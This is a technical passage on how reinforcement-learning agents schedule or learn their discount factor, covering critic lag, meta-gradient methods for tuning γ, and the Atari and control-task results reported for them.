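The critic in the earlier example correctly predicts 100 for a steady reward of 1. If γ rises from 0.99 to only 0.991, the correct value becomes about 111. One backup recalculates the estimate from its target, giving 1 + 0.991 × 100 = 100.1, which closes only 0.9% of the gap. After 111 backups, more than a third of the gap remains. Raising γ changes the correct values most when γ is already high, which is also when the critic recovers most slowly.

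The error does harm mainly because the agent corrects it faster in some states than in others. An equal error in every state would do little harm, because it would not change which action looks best. After the change to 0.991, the agent soon corrects the value of a state it visits often, while an equally good state it rarely visits still has a value near 100. The frequently visited state then looks better, so a rising γ can discourage exploration when rewards are positive.

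Dong and colleagues address this by adding any increase in the agent's horizon to every action value in the table. With rewards between 0 and 1, no true value can rise by more than that, so values that were too high remain too high, and neglected actions stay attractive. A neural network has no table to edit, but a designer can instead multiply all rewards by 1 − γ, so that a steady reward of 1 is worth 1 at any γ. However, this shrinks isolated rewards. A single reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth 0.61 at γ = 0.99 and 0.95 at γ = 0.999. Rescaling changes these values to 0.0061 and 0.00095, so the critic still has to change its estimate, but downward. Xu and colleagues instead give γ to the networks as an input.

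Wang and colleagues put a limit on how far behind the critic can fall. Their bound covers an agent that keeps its policy fixed, stores its values in a table and makes exact backups while γ changes from outside. If γ never exceeds β and never moves by more than η at a time, and the agent makes n backups between changes, the long-run error is at most

Rη / ((1 − β)² (1 − βⁿ))

where R is the largest reward. (For agents that also earn a bonus for acting randomly, R includes that bonus.) With one backup per change, the expression becomes Rη/(1 − β)³, the cube of the effective horizon times the size of the step. Two of the three factors come from the values themselves, since the derivative of 1/(1 − γ) is 1/(1 − γ)². The third comes from the slow catching up, as each backup removes only a fraction 1 − β of the error.

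The table gives the bound for a largest reward of 1 and changes in γ of at most one millionth.

| Backups per change | Error bound, γ up to 0.99 | Error bound, γ up to 0.999 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 10.5 | 666 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 1.6 | 158 |

With one backup per change, the error bound for the same small step is 1,000 times larger at a discount factor of 0.999 than at 0.99. Part of the increase is scale, because values at 0.999 can be ten times as large, but the bound is still 100 times larger relative to the largest possible value. At 0.999 the bound equals that largest value, 1,000, so it is uninformative. Doing 1,000 backups per change instead of one reduces the bound at 0.999 by a factor of more than 600.

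This suggests two rules of thumb. The first is to make smaller increases in γ as it approaches 1. The DQN schedule does this by making each increase 2% of 1 − γ, which shifts the correct values by about 2% of the largest possible value, whatever the current horizon. The second is to leave more time between increases as the horizon grows, because the number of backups needed to remove a given share of the error grows in proportion to the horizon. The DQN schedule does not do this, since it waits 250,000 steps whether the horizon is 20 or 100.

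The bound also has different implications for a preset schedule and a method that keeps adjusting γ. If the changes in γ die away, the error does too. A preset schedule stops changing γ once it reaches its ceiling, so in this idealized setting it causes no lasting error. A method that responds to a noisy signal may never stop changing γ, in which case its critic always lags behind. Wang and colleagues note that their result does not cover a γ that the agent itself learns, as in their own method, where γ and the critic influence each other.

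This lag cannot explain why DQN failed with γ above 0.99. When rewards are mostly positive and γ is rising, a lagging critic's estimates are too low, whereas DQN's were much too high. A high γ therefore carries two risks, and a slower schedule reduces only the risk that the critic lags behind changes in γ. The critic may still amplify its own errors after γ has stopped changing.

### Learning rates and old data

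Real agents update from samples and move each estimate only part of the way to its target. In a simple TD update with learning rate α, the agent in the steady-reward example removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of its error with each update. With α = 0.1, it needs about 1,000 updates to remove most of the error at γ = 0.99 and about 10,000 at γ = 0.999. A higher learning rate would speed this up but make the estimates noisier.

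The two groups that designed schedules chose opposite solutions. François-Lavet and colleagues cut the learning rate by 2% whenever they cut 1 − γ by 2%, so the product of learning rate and horizon stayed constant while γ was rising. They reasoned that a high learning rate is safe only while γ is low and errors fade quickly. The drawback is that, by the simple formula above, the agent removes its error 25 times more slowly per update at γ = 0.99 than at the start, because α and 1 − γ have each fallen fivefold. After γ stopped at 0.99 and the learning rate kept falling, DQN's estimated values came down, which they took as a sign that the overestimation was easing.

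Dong and colleagues use a larger learning rate for a longer horizon τ. On the Nth visit to a state and action, the rate is (1 + 2τ)/(N + 2τ). On the hundredth visit, it is 0.18 for a horizon of 10 and 0.67 for a horizon of 100, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary running average. Early targets contain poor estimates of later values, so their influence on the average should fade quickly. The agent can take such large steps partly because it caps every action value at τ, the highest total possible when each reward is at most 1, which prevents runaway overestimation. DQN has no equivalent cap, which may be why it needs smaller steps near γ = 1.

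DQN learns from a replay memory of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. None of these contains γ, so the agent can reuse old transitions after γ changes. It cannot reuse quantities computed with the old γ, such as stored multi-step returns or advantages. DQN also computes its targets with an older copy of its network, which it refreshes only at intervals, so after each change the targets still depend on values learned under the previous γ. The old transitions also come from a policy learned with a lower γ, which may seldom have visited the states that matter over a longer horizon.

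Some designers discard or renew the data. In the version of their agent that has a proven guarantee, Dong and colleagues reset the visit counts whenever the horizon changes, so the next visit overwrites the old value. The changes come at steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, doubling each time. The researchers say they included this forgetting only to simplify the proof. Wang and colleagues keep γ fixed while their PPO agent processes each batch of data.

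OpenAI Five largely avoided the issue because it used data quickly. In small-scale tests early in training, Berner and colleagues found that experience only a few minutes old slowed learning significantly, and that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. They therefore designed the system to use each sample about once, within a minute or so of collecting it. Because γ was annealed over a long training run, it would hardly have changed during the life of any sample. An agent with a large replay memory keeps samples much longer, so γ can change more while they are in use.

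### Starting too low

Starting with a very low discount factor can also fail, as Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) show in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. They built a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end, where moving left is the best action in every state at any γ. To rule out exploration as a cause, they updated every state and action in repeated sweeps. An agent with a separate table entry for each state learned the right policy at every γ, but an agent that shared its estimates between neighboring states failed when γ was below a threshold, which rose as the agent grouped more states together.

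Van Seijen and colleagues tested the usual explanation, that a low γ makes the difference in value between the best and second-best action too small to learn. They multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every difference 100 times larger, but the threshold hardly moved. Adding 100 to all the action values, which made the differences much smaller relative to the values, had no significant effect either.

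Their own explanation is that the differences vary too much in size from state to state. Take a simplified chain with a reward of 1 at the left exit, nothing at the right exit and no randomness. A wrong step adds two moves to the agent's path, so in a state d steps from the reward the difference is γ^(d−1) − γ^(d+1). Between the state next to the reward and one 48 steps further away, this difference shrinks by a factor of 1.6 at γ = 0.99, 157 at γ = 0.9 and about 280 trillion at γ = 0.5. Training on squared error may spread inaccuracies fairly evenly over the states. An inaccuracy that is harmless near the reward would then hide the correct step far away.

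To test the idea, they trained the agent on the logarithm of its values. In the simplified chain, the difference between the logarithms is −2 ln γ in every state, however far it is from the reward. The full method adds a small constant inside the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and learns positive and negative rewards separately. It also uses two learning rates, which it needs because averaging the logarithms of random outcomes underestimates the true value. With these changes, the agent that shared its estimates also succeeded on the chain at low discount factors.

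On Atari, Van Seijen and colleagues compared ordinary DQN with a logarithmic version, using six games to choose γ from values between 0.84 and 0.99. DQN did best at 0.99, and the logarithmic version at 0.96, a horizon of 25 steps. Much lower values, such as 0.1 and 0.5, did not improve the results. They doubt that the lower γ alone explains their version's good scores. For schedules, the chain results suggest a lower limit on γ as well as an upper one, at least where rewards are rare and a network estimates the values. The DQN schedule's starting value of about 0.95 was cautious in this respect.

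The final γ can also be wrong, even for a perfect learner. In another of their examples, the agent has 12 steps to collect several objects. With a high γ, it heads for the large one first and runs out of time before reaching the small one. With a low γ, it picks up the small one on the way and gets both. A schedule that raised γ to nearly 1 would train this agent to abandon the better policy.

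## Learning the discount factor by gradient

The meta-gradient method of Xu and colleagues adjusts γ according to how the agent performs after each update, whereas a preset schedule keeps raising γ whether or not the longer horizon improves the agent's behavior. The method trains the agent on one sample of experience and tests it on the next, an idea that goes back to Richard Sutton, who used it in 1992 to adjust learning rates.

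### From an update to a derivative

Let θ (theta) stand for the agent's parameters, meaning all the adjustable numbers in its policy and value networks. In the inner loop, the agent takes a sample of experience τ, a short run of states, actions and rewards, and updates its parameters:

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, γ)

Here f is the ordinary learning update. It depends on γ because γ is part of the target.

The outer loop then tests the updated agent on a second sample, τ′. It computes an error J′ using a reference discount γ′, which stays fixed throughout training. Since the test uses γ′, the training discount γ can affect J′ only through the new parameters. The chain rule of calculus splits this effect into two factors:

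∂J′/∂γ = ∂J′/∂θ′ · dθ′/dγ

The left factor is the change in the error for a small change in each parameter. The right factor is the change in each parameter if γ had been slightly higher during the update. If a higher γ would have moved the parameters in a direction that reduces the error, the product is negative and γ should rise. The outer loop therefore applies

γ ← γ − β · ∂J′/∂θ′ · z′

where β is the outer loop's own learning rate and z′, called the trace, is an estimate of dθ′/dγ.

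The method works for any setting that changes the update smoothly, including λ. It cannot adjust the number of steps in a multi-step return, because that is a whole number and the update has no derivative with respect to it.

Xu and colleagues keep γ between 0 and 1 by adjusting an unbounded number x and setting γ = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The effective horizon is then 1 + e^x, so increasing x by 0.001 lengthens the horizon by about 0.1%, whether it is 20 steps or 200. As in the DQN schedule, γ changes by smaller amounts as it approaches 1.

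### One step by hand

Suppose an agent estimates a state's value at 5 and has a learning rate of 0.1. It receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state with an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 10 and becomes 5.5. With γ = 0.91, the target would be 10.1 and the new estimate 5.51. The sensitivity of the new estimate to γ is therefore 0.1 × 10 = 1.

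The agent visits the state again and collects a second sample, whose return under γ′ is G. The error is (G − 5.5)², and its slope with respect to the estimate is −2(G − 5.5). Multiplying this slope by the sensitivity of 1 gives the meta-gradient.

| Held-out return G | Error | Meta-gradient | Change in γ if β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 42.25 | −13 | +0.013 |
| 10 | 20.25 | −9 | +0.009 |
| 3 | 6.25 | +5 | −0.005 |

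A held-out return of 12 raises γ because the estimate was too low, and a return of 3 lowers it. In the middle row, γ = 0.9 already gave a target of exactly 10, yet γ still rises because a target above 10 would bring the estimate to 10 sooner. The outer loop adjusts γ to improve the next test result, so the adjustment can compensate for slow learning.

In an actor-critic agent, γ also affects the policy through the advantage. Suppose an action's only reward is 2, received after a one-step delay, and the critic expected a return of 1.9. The advantage is 2γ − 1.9, so the update makes the action less likely at γ = 0.9, where the advantage is −0.1, and more likely at γ = 0.99, where it is +0.08. If similar actions in the second sample do better than the critic expects under γ′, the outer loop raises γ. For actor-critic agents, Xu and colleagues use J′ to evaluate only the policy and leave out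 the critic's prediction error.

### What a trace decay of zero discards

The worked step counts only the effect of γ on the latest update. Earlier updates also used γ, so the parameters θ already depended on it. If γ had been constant, the full sensitivity would follow the rule

dθ′/dγ = (I + ∂f/∂θ) · dθ/dγ + ∂f/∂γ

The last term is the effect on the current update, and the term before it carries forward the effects on all earlier updates. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged.) The matrix ∂f/∂θ has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. Xu and colleagues replace the exact rule with a cheap approximation:

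z′ = μz + ∂f/∂γ

The trace decay μ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of γ's effect through earlier updates is kept. The Atari experiments use μ = 0, which discards that effect entirely.

Setting the decay to zero can miss most of γ's long-run effect on the value. With a steady reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the correct value is 10. At that value, with a learning rate of 0.1, the current update has a sensitivity to γ of 1, while the long-run sensitivity is 1/(1 − γ)² = 100. The exact rule approaches 100 gradually, because each update keeps 99% of the earlier sensitivity and adds 1. A decay of zero keeps only the current update's sensitivity, which is one hundredth of the long-run effect.

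In this example the loss is harmless, since the sign is right and a larger β could make up the difference. It matters more when the benefits of a longer horizon arrive late. If the next state's estimated value is still zero, a one-step target does not change with γ, however large the later rewards are. The outer loop then gets no signal to raise γ until the critic's estimates reflect those rewards. Longer samples help because rewards observed within the sample enter the target directly.

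A conference reviewer of the paper by Xu and colleagues argued that a decay of zero discards nothing important, because θ is already fixed when the outer loop acts and changing γ cannot alter past updates. On this view, a decay of zero gives the exact derivative for the next update, and a higher decay only adds a kind of momentum. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same construction to train a different coefficient, also holds the starting parameters fixed.

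The reviewer is right about the next update, but one update is weak evidence of the effect of keeping a higher γ for hundreds of them. A compromise is to look a few updates ahead. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) keeps the meta-parameters fixed for five updates and differentiates through all five. Differentiating through the agent's whole history would take too much computation, and *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) adds that it might also give a poor gradient, because the learning problem keeps changing. The 2018 paper does not report an Atari run with a decay above zero, so it provides no evidence on how much the choice matters.

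### A chain of signal and noise

Xu and colleagues first illustrated the method on a chain of ten steps with no actions, where the agent only predicts the total reward. Leaving an odd-numbered "signal" state always gives a reward of 0.1. Leaving an even-numbered "noise" state gives a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent learns a separate γ for each state. The reference discount is 1, so the test compares the agent's predictions with the undiscounted sum of the observed rewards.

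Averaged over ten runs, γ became high in the signal states and low in the noise states over about 2,000 episodes. In this set-up, a state's γ multiplies all the rewards that follow the agent's arrival there. A low γ in a noise state therefore shrinks the random reward the agent is about to receive, while a high γ in a signal state preserves most of the reward of 0.1.

The same reviewer found this puzzling, because a low γ also cuts off every later reward. The expected total from the first state is 0.5, but with γ = 0 in the second state, only the first 0.1 remains, so the prediction is 0.4 too low.

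The low γ can still help, because the full total is very noisy. The five random rewards together have a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than four times the expected total. If an agent learns from full totals at a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate fluctuates with a variance of about 0.26. Cutting off the later rewards gives a smaller squared error of 0.16. At a learning rate of 0.01, the variance falls to about 0.025, and using the full total is better. As in the earlier results on limited data, a short horizon helps only while the estimates are noisy.

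The second sample is essential. If the outer loop tested the agent on the episode it had just learned from, the same random reward would appear in both the update and the test. Copying that reward into the estimate would then reduce the error, so γ would rise in the noise states. Xu and colleagues raise this concern about a similar method that reused its samples, by Zheng, Oh and Singh in the same year.

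Even with separate data, learning γ can fail if the test depends on the γ being learned. A lower γ makes the target depend less on later value estimates, which can shrink the TD error without improving the agent. Wang and colleagues compared their method with one that trained γ(s) on TD errors from held-out data. In that version, the average γ fell to 0.900, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments they report. With SAC, a common actor-critic algorithm, it scored 616 on a simulated humanoid robot, compared with 5,371 for a fixed γ. The meta-gradient method avoids this problem by using a fixed γ′.

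### Fifty-seven Atari games

The main experiment used IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. Xu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with the same settings for every game. Each agent learned one γ for the whole game, because learning a separate γ for each state had not helped significantly in preliminary tests.

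They reported the median human-normalized score, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. They started the test games either from positions sampled from human play ("human starts") or, as in training, with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing ("no-op starts").

IMPALA originally used γ = 0.99, but Xu and colleagues found that 0.995 worked much better, so they ran every comparison at both values. The number in each column heading is γ for the agents with a fixed discount factor and γ′ for the agents that learned it.

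| What the agent learned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither γ nor λ | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ only | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ only | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Learning γ raised the median by about 89 percentage points over the original setting of 0.99, on both human starts and no-op starts. Compared with the tuned value of 0.995, the gain was 56 points on human starts but only 18 on no-op starts.

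Much of the improvement over the original IMPALA did not require meta-learning. Raising the fixed γ from 0.99 to 0.995 added 67.5 points on human starts and 65.3 on no-op starts. Learning γ then added less than this to the tuned agent in both cases. Learning λ alone made little difference and lowered the no-op scores.

Xu and colleagues summarize the improvement as "between 30% and 80%", which matches the gains in percentage points for the agent that learned both γ and λ. Relative to the baseline scores, those gains are 12% to 53%.

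The 18-point gain is also small compared with other sources of variation. Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, rebuilt the fixed agent with γ = 0.995 in different software. Its median over three runs per game was 243%, 14 points below the original 257.1%, although the method was the same. The median over 57 games is also just the score in the 29th-ranked game, so it does not show how many games improved. The reviewer noted that the method clearly hurt performance in some games.

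The method needs no additional experience, because it can train on one sample and test on another, then swap them. It does need more computation, which slowed training from about 20,000 to 13,000 environment steps per second and made a run take about 50% longer.

These were strong results for 2018. Rainbow, the leading Atari agent that Xu and colleagues compared against, scored 153% on human starts and 223% on no-op starts, although with a shallower network. By 2020, MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, had reached 731% with the same number of frames. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* describes a newer system that learns its whole update rule by meta-gradient.

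### Giving the networks γ as an input

A meta-gradient may change γ at every update, so the critic doesn't have time to adapt to each new γ. Xu and colleagues therefore give γ to the policy and value networks as an input, along with the state. A small trainable layer first converts γ into 16 numbers. The critic learns how values depend on γ, so it can adjust its predictions as soon as γ changes, provided it has learned this relationship well around the new γ.

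The reviewer pointed out another benefit of giving the critic the discount factor as an input. The agent trains with γ, but the outer loop measures performance at γ′ and so needs value estimates for γ′. The same critic can provide estimates for both discount factors.

Learning γ worked worse than keeping it fixed when the networks did not receive its current value as an input. With γ′ = 0.995, the agent without this input scored 183% on human starts, compared with 211.9% for a fixed γ and 267.9% for the full method.

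Zahavy and colleagues found a much smaller loss. In their version, learning γ without the input changed the median from 243% to 240%. When they added the input and learned both γ and λ, the median rose to 280.6%, close to the original result of 287.6%. The two studies differ on how much omitting the input hurts, but learning γ without it did not beat a fixed γ in either study.

Giving the agent γ as an input also makes the gains harder to explain. The agent learns to predict rewards over several horizons, and practice on related predictions can improve a network even if the agent never uses them to choose actions. The reviewer asked whether the gain came from this additional training rather than from a better γ, and also wanted a comparison with the best fixed γ for each game, since a single value for all 57 games is an easy baseline to beat. Xu and colleagues supplied further results on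 both points during the review, and the reviewer then recommended acceptance.

The input does not help every agent. Zahavy and colleagues also built an agent that tunes many more settings and trains additional policies and critics, each with its own discount factor. It scored 364% without the input and about 307% with it, and they did not establish why.

### The discount factor that stays fixed

Xu and colleagues hope that their approach will let agents tune their own settings. It replaces a fixed γ with a learned one, but someone still has to choose γ′. The researchers chose it by training the ordinary agent with four fixed values of γ.

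| Fixed γ | Human starts | No-op starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 144.4% | 191.8% |
| 0.995 | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| 0.998 | 208.5% | 210.7% |
| 0.999 | 114.9% | 153.0% |

The best value, 0.995, then became γ′. Automatic tuning should make this kind of manual search unnecessary. The reviewer also questioned the choice, since the best γ for an ordinary agent may not be the best γ′ for an adaptive one.

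The results depend on the hand-chosen γ′, though learning γ alone made the agent less sensitive to that choice. Raising the fixed agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 changed its median score by more than 65 points with either kind of start. For the agent that learned only γ, the same increase in γ′ added 35 points on human starts and subtracted 5 on no-op starts. The agent that learned both γ and λ was more sensitive, gaining 71 points on human starts and 45 on no-op starts. Xu and colleagues report results for adaptive agents at only these two values of γ′, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a poor choice such as 0.999.

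Zahavy and colleagues tested a wider range of γ′ with their larger agent, trying five values in five randomly chosen games. They compared each result with that of an ordinary agent that used the same value as its fixed γ. The self-tuning agent did better in 72% of cases. In two games, James Bond and Chopper Command, lowering the value hurt both agents, but the self-tuning one less. Because the self-tuning agent learns many settings at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning γ. Zahavy and colleagues stress that it is "not a fully parameter-free algorithm" and still depends on the settings of the outer loop.

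The discount factor of that agent's main policy started at about 0.99 and converged to 0.995, the value of γ′. The researchers saw this pattern across games. It fits the earlier theory, with γ′ as the evaluation discount. The outer loop may still help by choosing a good path for γ during training, but in this case the designers had already chosen the value γ converged to when they set γ′.

The method also adds its own settings: the outer learning rate, the trace decay, the number of samples in each test and the size of the γ input. Xu and colleagues chose these by a search on six of the 57 games, then used the same values for all 57.

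Setting γ′ to 1 worked on the ten-step chain, where the agent observes every reward until the end, but it doesn't settle the choice for Atari, even though the Atari score is an undiscounted total. In the Atari experiments, each sample covers only 20 steps, and the critic has to estimate everything after that. For a steady reward at γ′ = 0.995, the 20 observed rewards make up less than 10% of the return, so the outer loop's evaluation of γ depends largely on the critic's predictions. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) shows that a critic trained with a lower γ can push γ down when it should go up.

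## Short-sightedness in the meta-gradient itself, and later versions of the method

A meta-gradient adjusts γ according to how well the agent performs after its next update or next few updates. Training takes many thousands of updates, and a setting that helps immediately may hurt later. This myopia is separate from the agent's own horizon, which γ sets in environment steps. The outer loop's horizon is measured in learning updates, so it can be short even when the reference discount γ′ is 1. The meta-gradient then leaves out how γ affects later learning.

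Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this effect for the learning rate and momentum (how much of the previous update carries over into the next), not for γ. As a test problem, they minimized a noisy bowl-shaped function of 1,000 variables, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Cutting the learning rate lowers the loss immediately by damping the random jitter in the steep directions, but it also slows progress in the flat directions, where the loss stays high.

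A schedule that chose the best settings for each single step ended with a loss of 63.9 after 250 steps, worse than the 42.2 reached with the best fixed settings. A schedule optimized for the final result reached 4.25. The bias appeared only with noise; without it, the one-step schedule matched the optimized one. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a learning-rate schedule tuned to do well after 100 steps than with one tuned for all 20,000.

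### How a short test can lower γ

A two-state example shows how the same thing can happen to γ. State A gives no reward and leads to state B, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Both states are worth 10 if γ′ is 1. The critic starts with estimates of 0 for A and −5 for B, and each update moves both estimates halfway to their targets. The target for B is 10, and the target for A is γ times the current estimate of B. The outer loop tests the estimate of A.

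| Updates before the test | Estimate of B | Estimate of A at γ = 0.9 | Sensitivity of A's estimate to γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −2.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.13 | 2.81 | +3.13 |
| 4 | 9.06 | 5.06 | +5.63 |

The estimate of A is too low in every row, so the outer loop moves γ in whichever direction raises it. That means lowering γ after one update, because a higher γ passes on more of B's bad estimate, but raising it after three. The mistake corrects itself here, since the outer loop raises γ even with a one-update test once B's estimate is positive. In a larger task it could last longer, because an agent that has become short-sighted may stop visiting the states where a long horizon is useful.

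The lasting damage is clearer when the meta-gradient tunes exploration. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on a small grid with two items, one worth +1 and the other −1, whose values swapped every 100,000 steps. A meta-gradient tuned how strongly the learning rule encouraged random actions. Acting less randomly increases reward immediately, but the agent needs random actions to discover a swap. Unless the outer objective also rewarded randomness, the ordinary meta-gradient kept reducing exploration until the agent could no longer adapt.

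### Looking more updates ahead

The obvious remedy is to test γ after several updates and differentiate through all of them. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach in *One Step at a Time*. Their agent makes n trial updates with the current settings, collecting new experience for each, and computes the meta-gradient from the result. It then keeps only the first update. Changing n therefore affects the quality of the meta-gradient but not the agent's own learning rule.

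They tested the method on Snake, a game in which a snake grows by one cell with each fruit it eats and must avoid running into itself. The highest possible return on their 12-by-12 board is 143. The outer loop tuned γ, λ and the weights of two terms in the loss. Both γ and γ′ started at 0.99, and γ′ stayed fixed.

| Updates looked ahead | Final return (standard deviation over three seeds) | Spread of the meta-gradient, relative to one update |
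|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 (3) | – |
| 1 | 85 (28) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 (15) | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 (7) | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 (9) | 23.5 |
| 3, mixed | 115 (2) | 1.7 |
| 5, mixed | 113 (12) | 2.6 |

Three updates gave a better average than one, but ten did not. Of the four settings, γ seemed to track performance most closely, and it adapted more slowly when the lookahead was too short or too long. Bonnet and colleagues also observed that a γ above 0.99 would have performed better, so some of the gain over fixed settings may be due to a poor starting value.

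They attribute the decline after three updates to noise. On the ten-step chain of signal and noise states described earlier, they could average 256 meta-gradients at every step, which removes most of the noise. Looking further ahead then made learning faster and more accurate. The exact rule for the sensitivity to γ multiplies the earlier sensitivity by a matrix, I + ∂f/∂θ, at each update. If this matrix stretches some direction by a factor of 1.5, nine multiplications stretch it, and any noise in it, by a factor of about 38.

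The "mixed" rows use a compromise modeled on λ. The agent computes the meta-gradient after one update, after two, and so on up to n, then averages them with weights that shrink by a factor κ. Bonnet and colleagues set κ so that 1/(1 − κ) = n. For n = 3, κ is two thirds and the weights are 47%, 32% and 21%. This averaging cut the spread by almost two thirds without lowering the return, but it doesn't reduce the need for data. The ten-update version collects experience for nine updates that it throws away, so long lookaheads would do much worse in a fair comparison where experience is scarce.

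### Errors that averaging does not remove

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) identifies two errors in meta-gradient estimates that, unlike noise, do not average out over many samples.

One arises because the outer loop evaluates parameters that already contain noise from the inner updates. Suppose performance is best when a parameter is 0 and falls with its square. Noisy updates that land on 0 on average still perform worse than an update that lands exactly on 0. In the same way, the average gradient at the noisy parameters differs from the gradient at their average. After K updates, each estimated from m episodes, this error is at most proportional to

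((1 + αc)^K − 1) · σ / (c√m)

where α is the learning rate, σ is the noise in the inner gradient and c measures how sharply that gradient changes with the parameters. If αc is 0.1, the bound is 16 times larger for ten updates than for one. Collecting four times as many episodes halves it.

Liu and colleagues measure this error against an ideal agent whose inner updates have no sampling noise. Real agents learn from noisy updates, so a meta-gradient that reflects the noise isn't necessarily wrong for them.

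The other error arises because the software that computes the derivative treats the sampled experience as fixed. This is correct for a single update, because the agent collected the data before γ could affect the policy. With two or more updates, a different γ in the first would have changed the policy, and therefore the experience used in the second. The standard calculation omits this effect. Liu and colleagues show that a bound on the resulting error is zero for one update and can grow rapidly with more. They call one-update methods "coincidentally" unbiased in this respect. A longer lookahead therefore makes the meta-gradient less short-sighted, but also makes the estimate less accurate. The omission may also have contributed to the decline on Snake, though not to any result on the chain, where the agent takes no actions.

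Liu and colleagues tested a corrected estimator on eight Atari games, with a three-update lookahead for γ and λ. It performed substantially better than the uncorrected version. But the ordinary actor-critic agent, with no tuning, could also beat the uncorrected version, so looking further ahead does not guarantee an improvement over a fixed γ.

### Tuning many settings together

Zahavy and colleagues' self-tuning agent kept the one-update test but tuned more settings. Its fuller version, STACX, has a main policy and critic plus two auxiliary pairs, which share the lower layers of the network but never choose actions. Each pair has six learned settings: γ, λ, the weights of three loss terms, and a coefficient that controls how the agent corrects for slightly outdated experience. The outer loop adjusts all of them to improve only the main policy.

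While the main γ settled at γ′, the auxiliary discount factors kept changing and often fell. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that this lets the agent reason about several horizons, but they note that the changes show only that the settings adapt, not that the adaptation helps.

STACX, the agent that scored 364% on Atari, was also tested on a set of simulated control tasks, with γ′ set to 0.99. Self-tuning raised the mean score from 217 to 389 out of 1,000 when the agent received measurements such as joint positions, and from 108 to 202 when it learned from images. Scores improved as the outer loop tuned more settings, so these gains are little evidence of the effect of adapting γ. Tuning γ alone had made almost no difference on Atari. *Online Hyper-parameter Tuning in Off-policy Learning via Evolutionary Strategies* (2020) also reports no significant gain from adapting γ in TD3, another actor-critic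 algorithm.

### A target from further updates

Bootstrapped Meta-Learning addresses the short-sighted test directly. Flennerhag and colleagues applied it to STACX without changing how the agent itself learns. The procedure has three steps:

1. The agent makes an ordinary update with its current learned settings.
2. From there, a temporary copy makes L further updates. All but the last use the learned settings, and the last uses fixed, hand-chosen ones. The copy's final policy becomes the target.
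3. The outer loop adjusts the settings so that the single update in step 1 would have landed closer to the target.

The name comes from the resemblance to bootstrapping in a critic, which also learns from a later estimate. The outer loop differentiates only through the first update and treats the target as fixed, so it avoids the long chain of matrices that amplified noise in Snake. It measures closeness by how much the two policies' action probabilities differ and, in some versions, also by how much their value estimates differ.

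| Version, on 57 Atari games | Median score |
|---|---|
| STACX, as rebuilt for the comparison | about 350% |
| Target one update ahead, matching policies | about 500% |
| Target one update ahead, matching policies and values | about 520% |
| Target four updates ahead, matching both | about 610% |

These were the best results of their time for agents without a model of the game. Flennerhag and colleagues credit about 45% of the improvement to using a better optimizer to produce the target, 25% to the way they measured closeness, and the remaining 30%, or roughly 80 percentage points, to the longer lookahead. The lookahead's share is less certain because they also tightened a limit on gradient size for the four-update version. Differentiating through more updates instead generally lowered scores. As with STACX, the outer loop tuned many settings at once, so the share due to γ is unknown.

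The fixed settings in the last update, which include a discount factor of 0.995, were essential. When the researchers used learned settings for every update on the small grid, the outer loop was optimizing toward a target that its own settings had produced. It pushed exploration to the maximum, and performance collapsed. The hand-set discount therefore helps to stabilize the learned one. The researchers also set the discount to zero whenever the player lost a life, so that the agent would ignore all rewards after that point.

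### Learning the whole target

Even with a learned γ, the return is still a discounted sum. In 2020, Xu and colleagues replaced that formula with a neural network in a method called FRODO. The network processes a short run of experience in reverse order, including the rewards and the critic's estimates, and outputs a target for each step. The agent moves its critic towards these targets and uses them to compute advantages. After five updates, the outer loop evaluates the agent with an ordinary actor-critic loss and adjusts the network by meta-gradient.

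In a simple game of catching a falling pellet, FRODO learned to bootstrap without being designed to do so. Each update used only three steps of experience, too few to show whether a distant pellet would be caught, yet the agent learned to play perfectly. On the 57 Atari games, FRODO learned more slowly than the ordinary agent at first but eventually overtook its median score. That run lasted 16 billion frames, 80 times the usual 200 million.

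FRODO has no single training discount to tune, but designers still supply a discount in three places. The target network receives it as an input, and the outer loop uses it to compute the return in its test. It also appears in a penalty that pushes each target G towards consistency with the next one:

(r + γG′ − G)²

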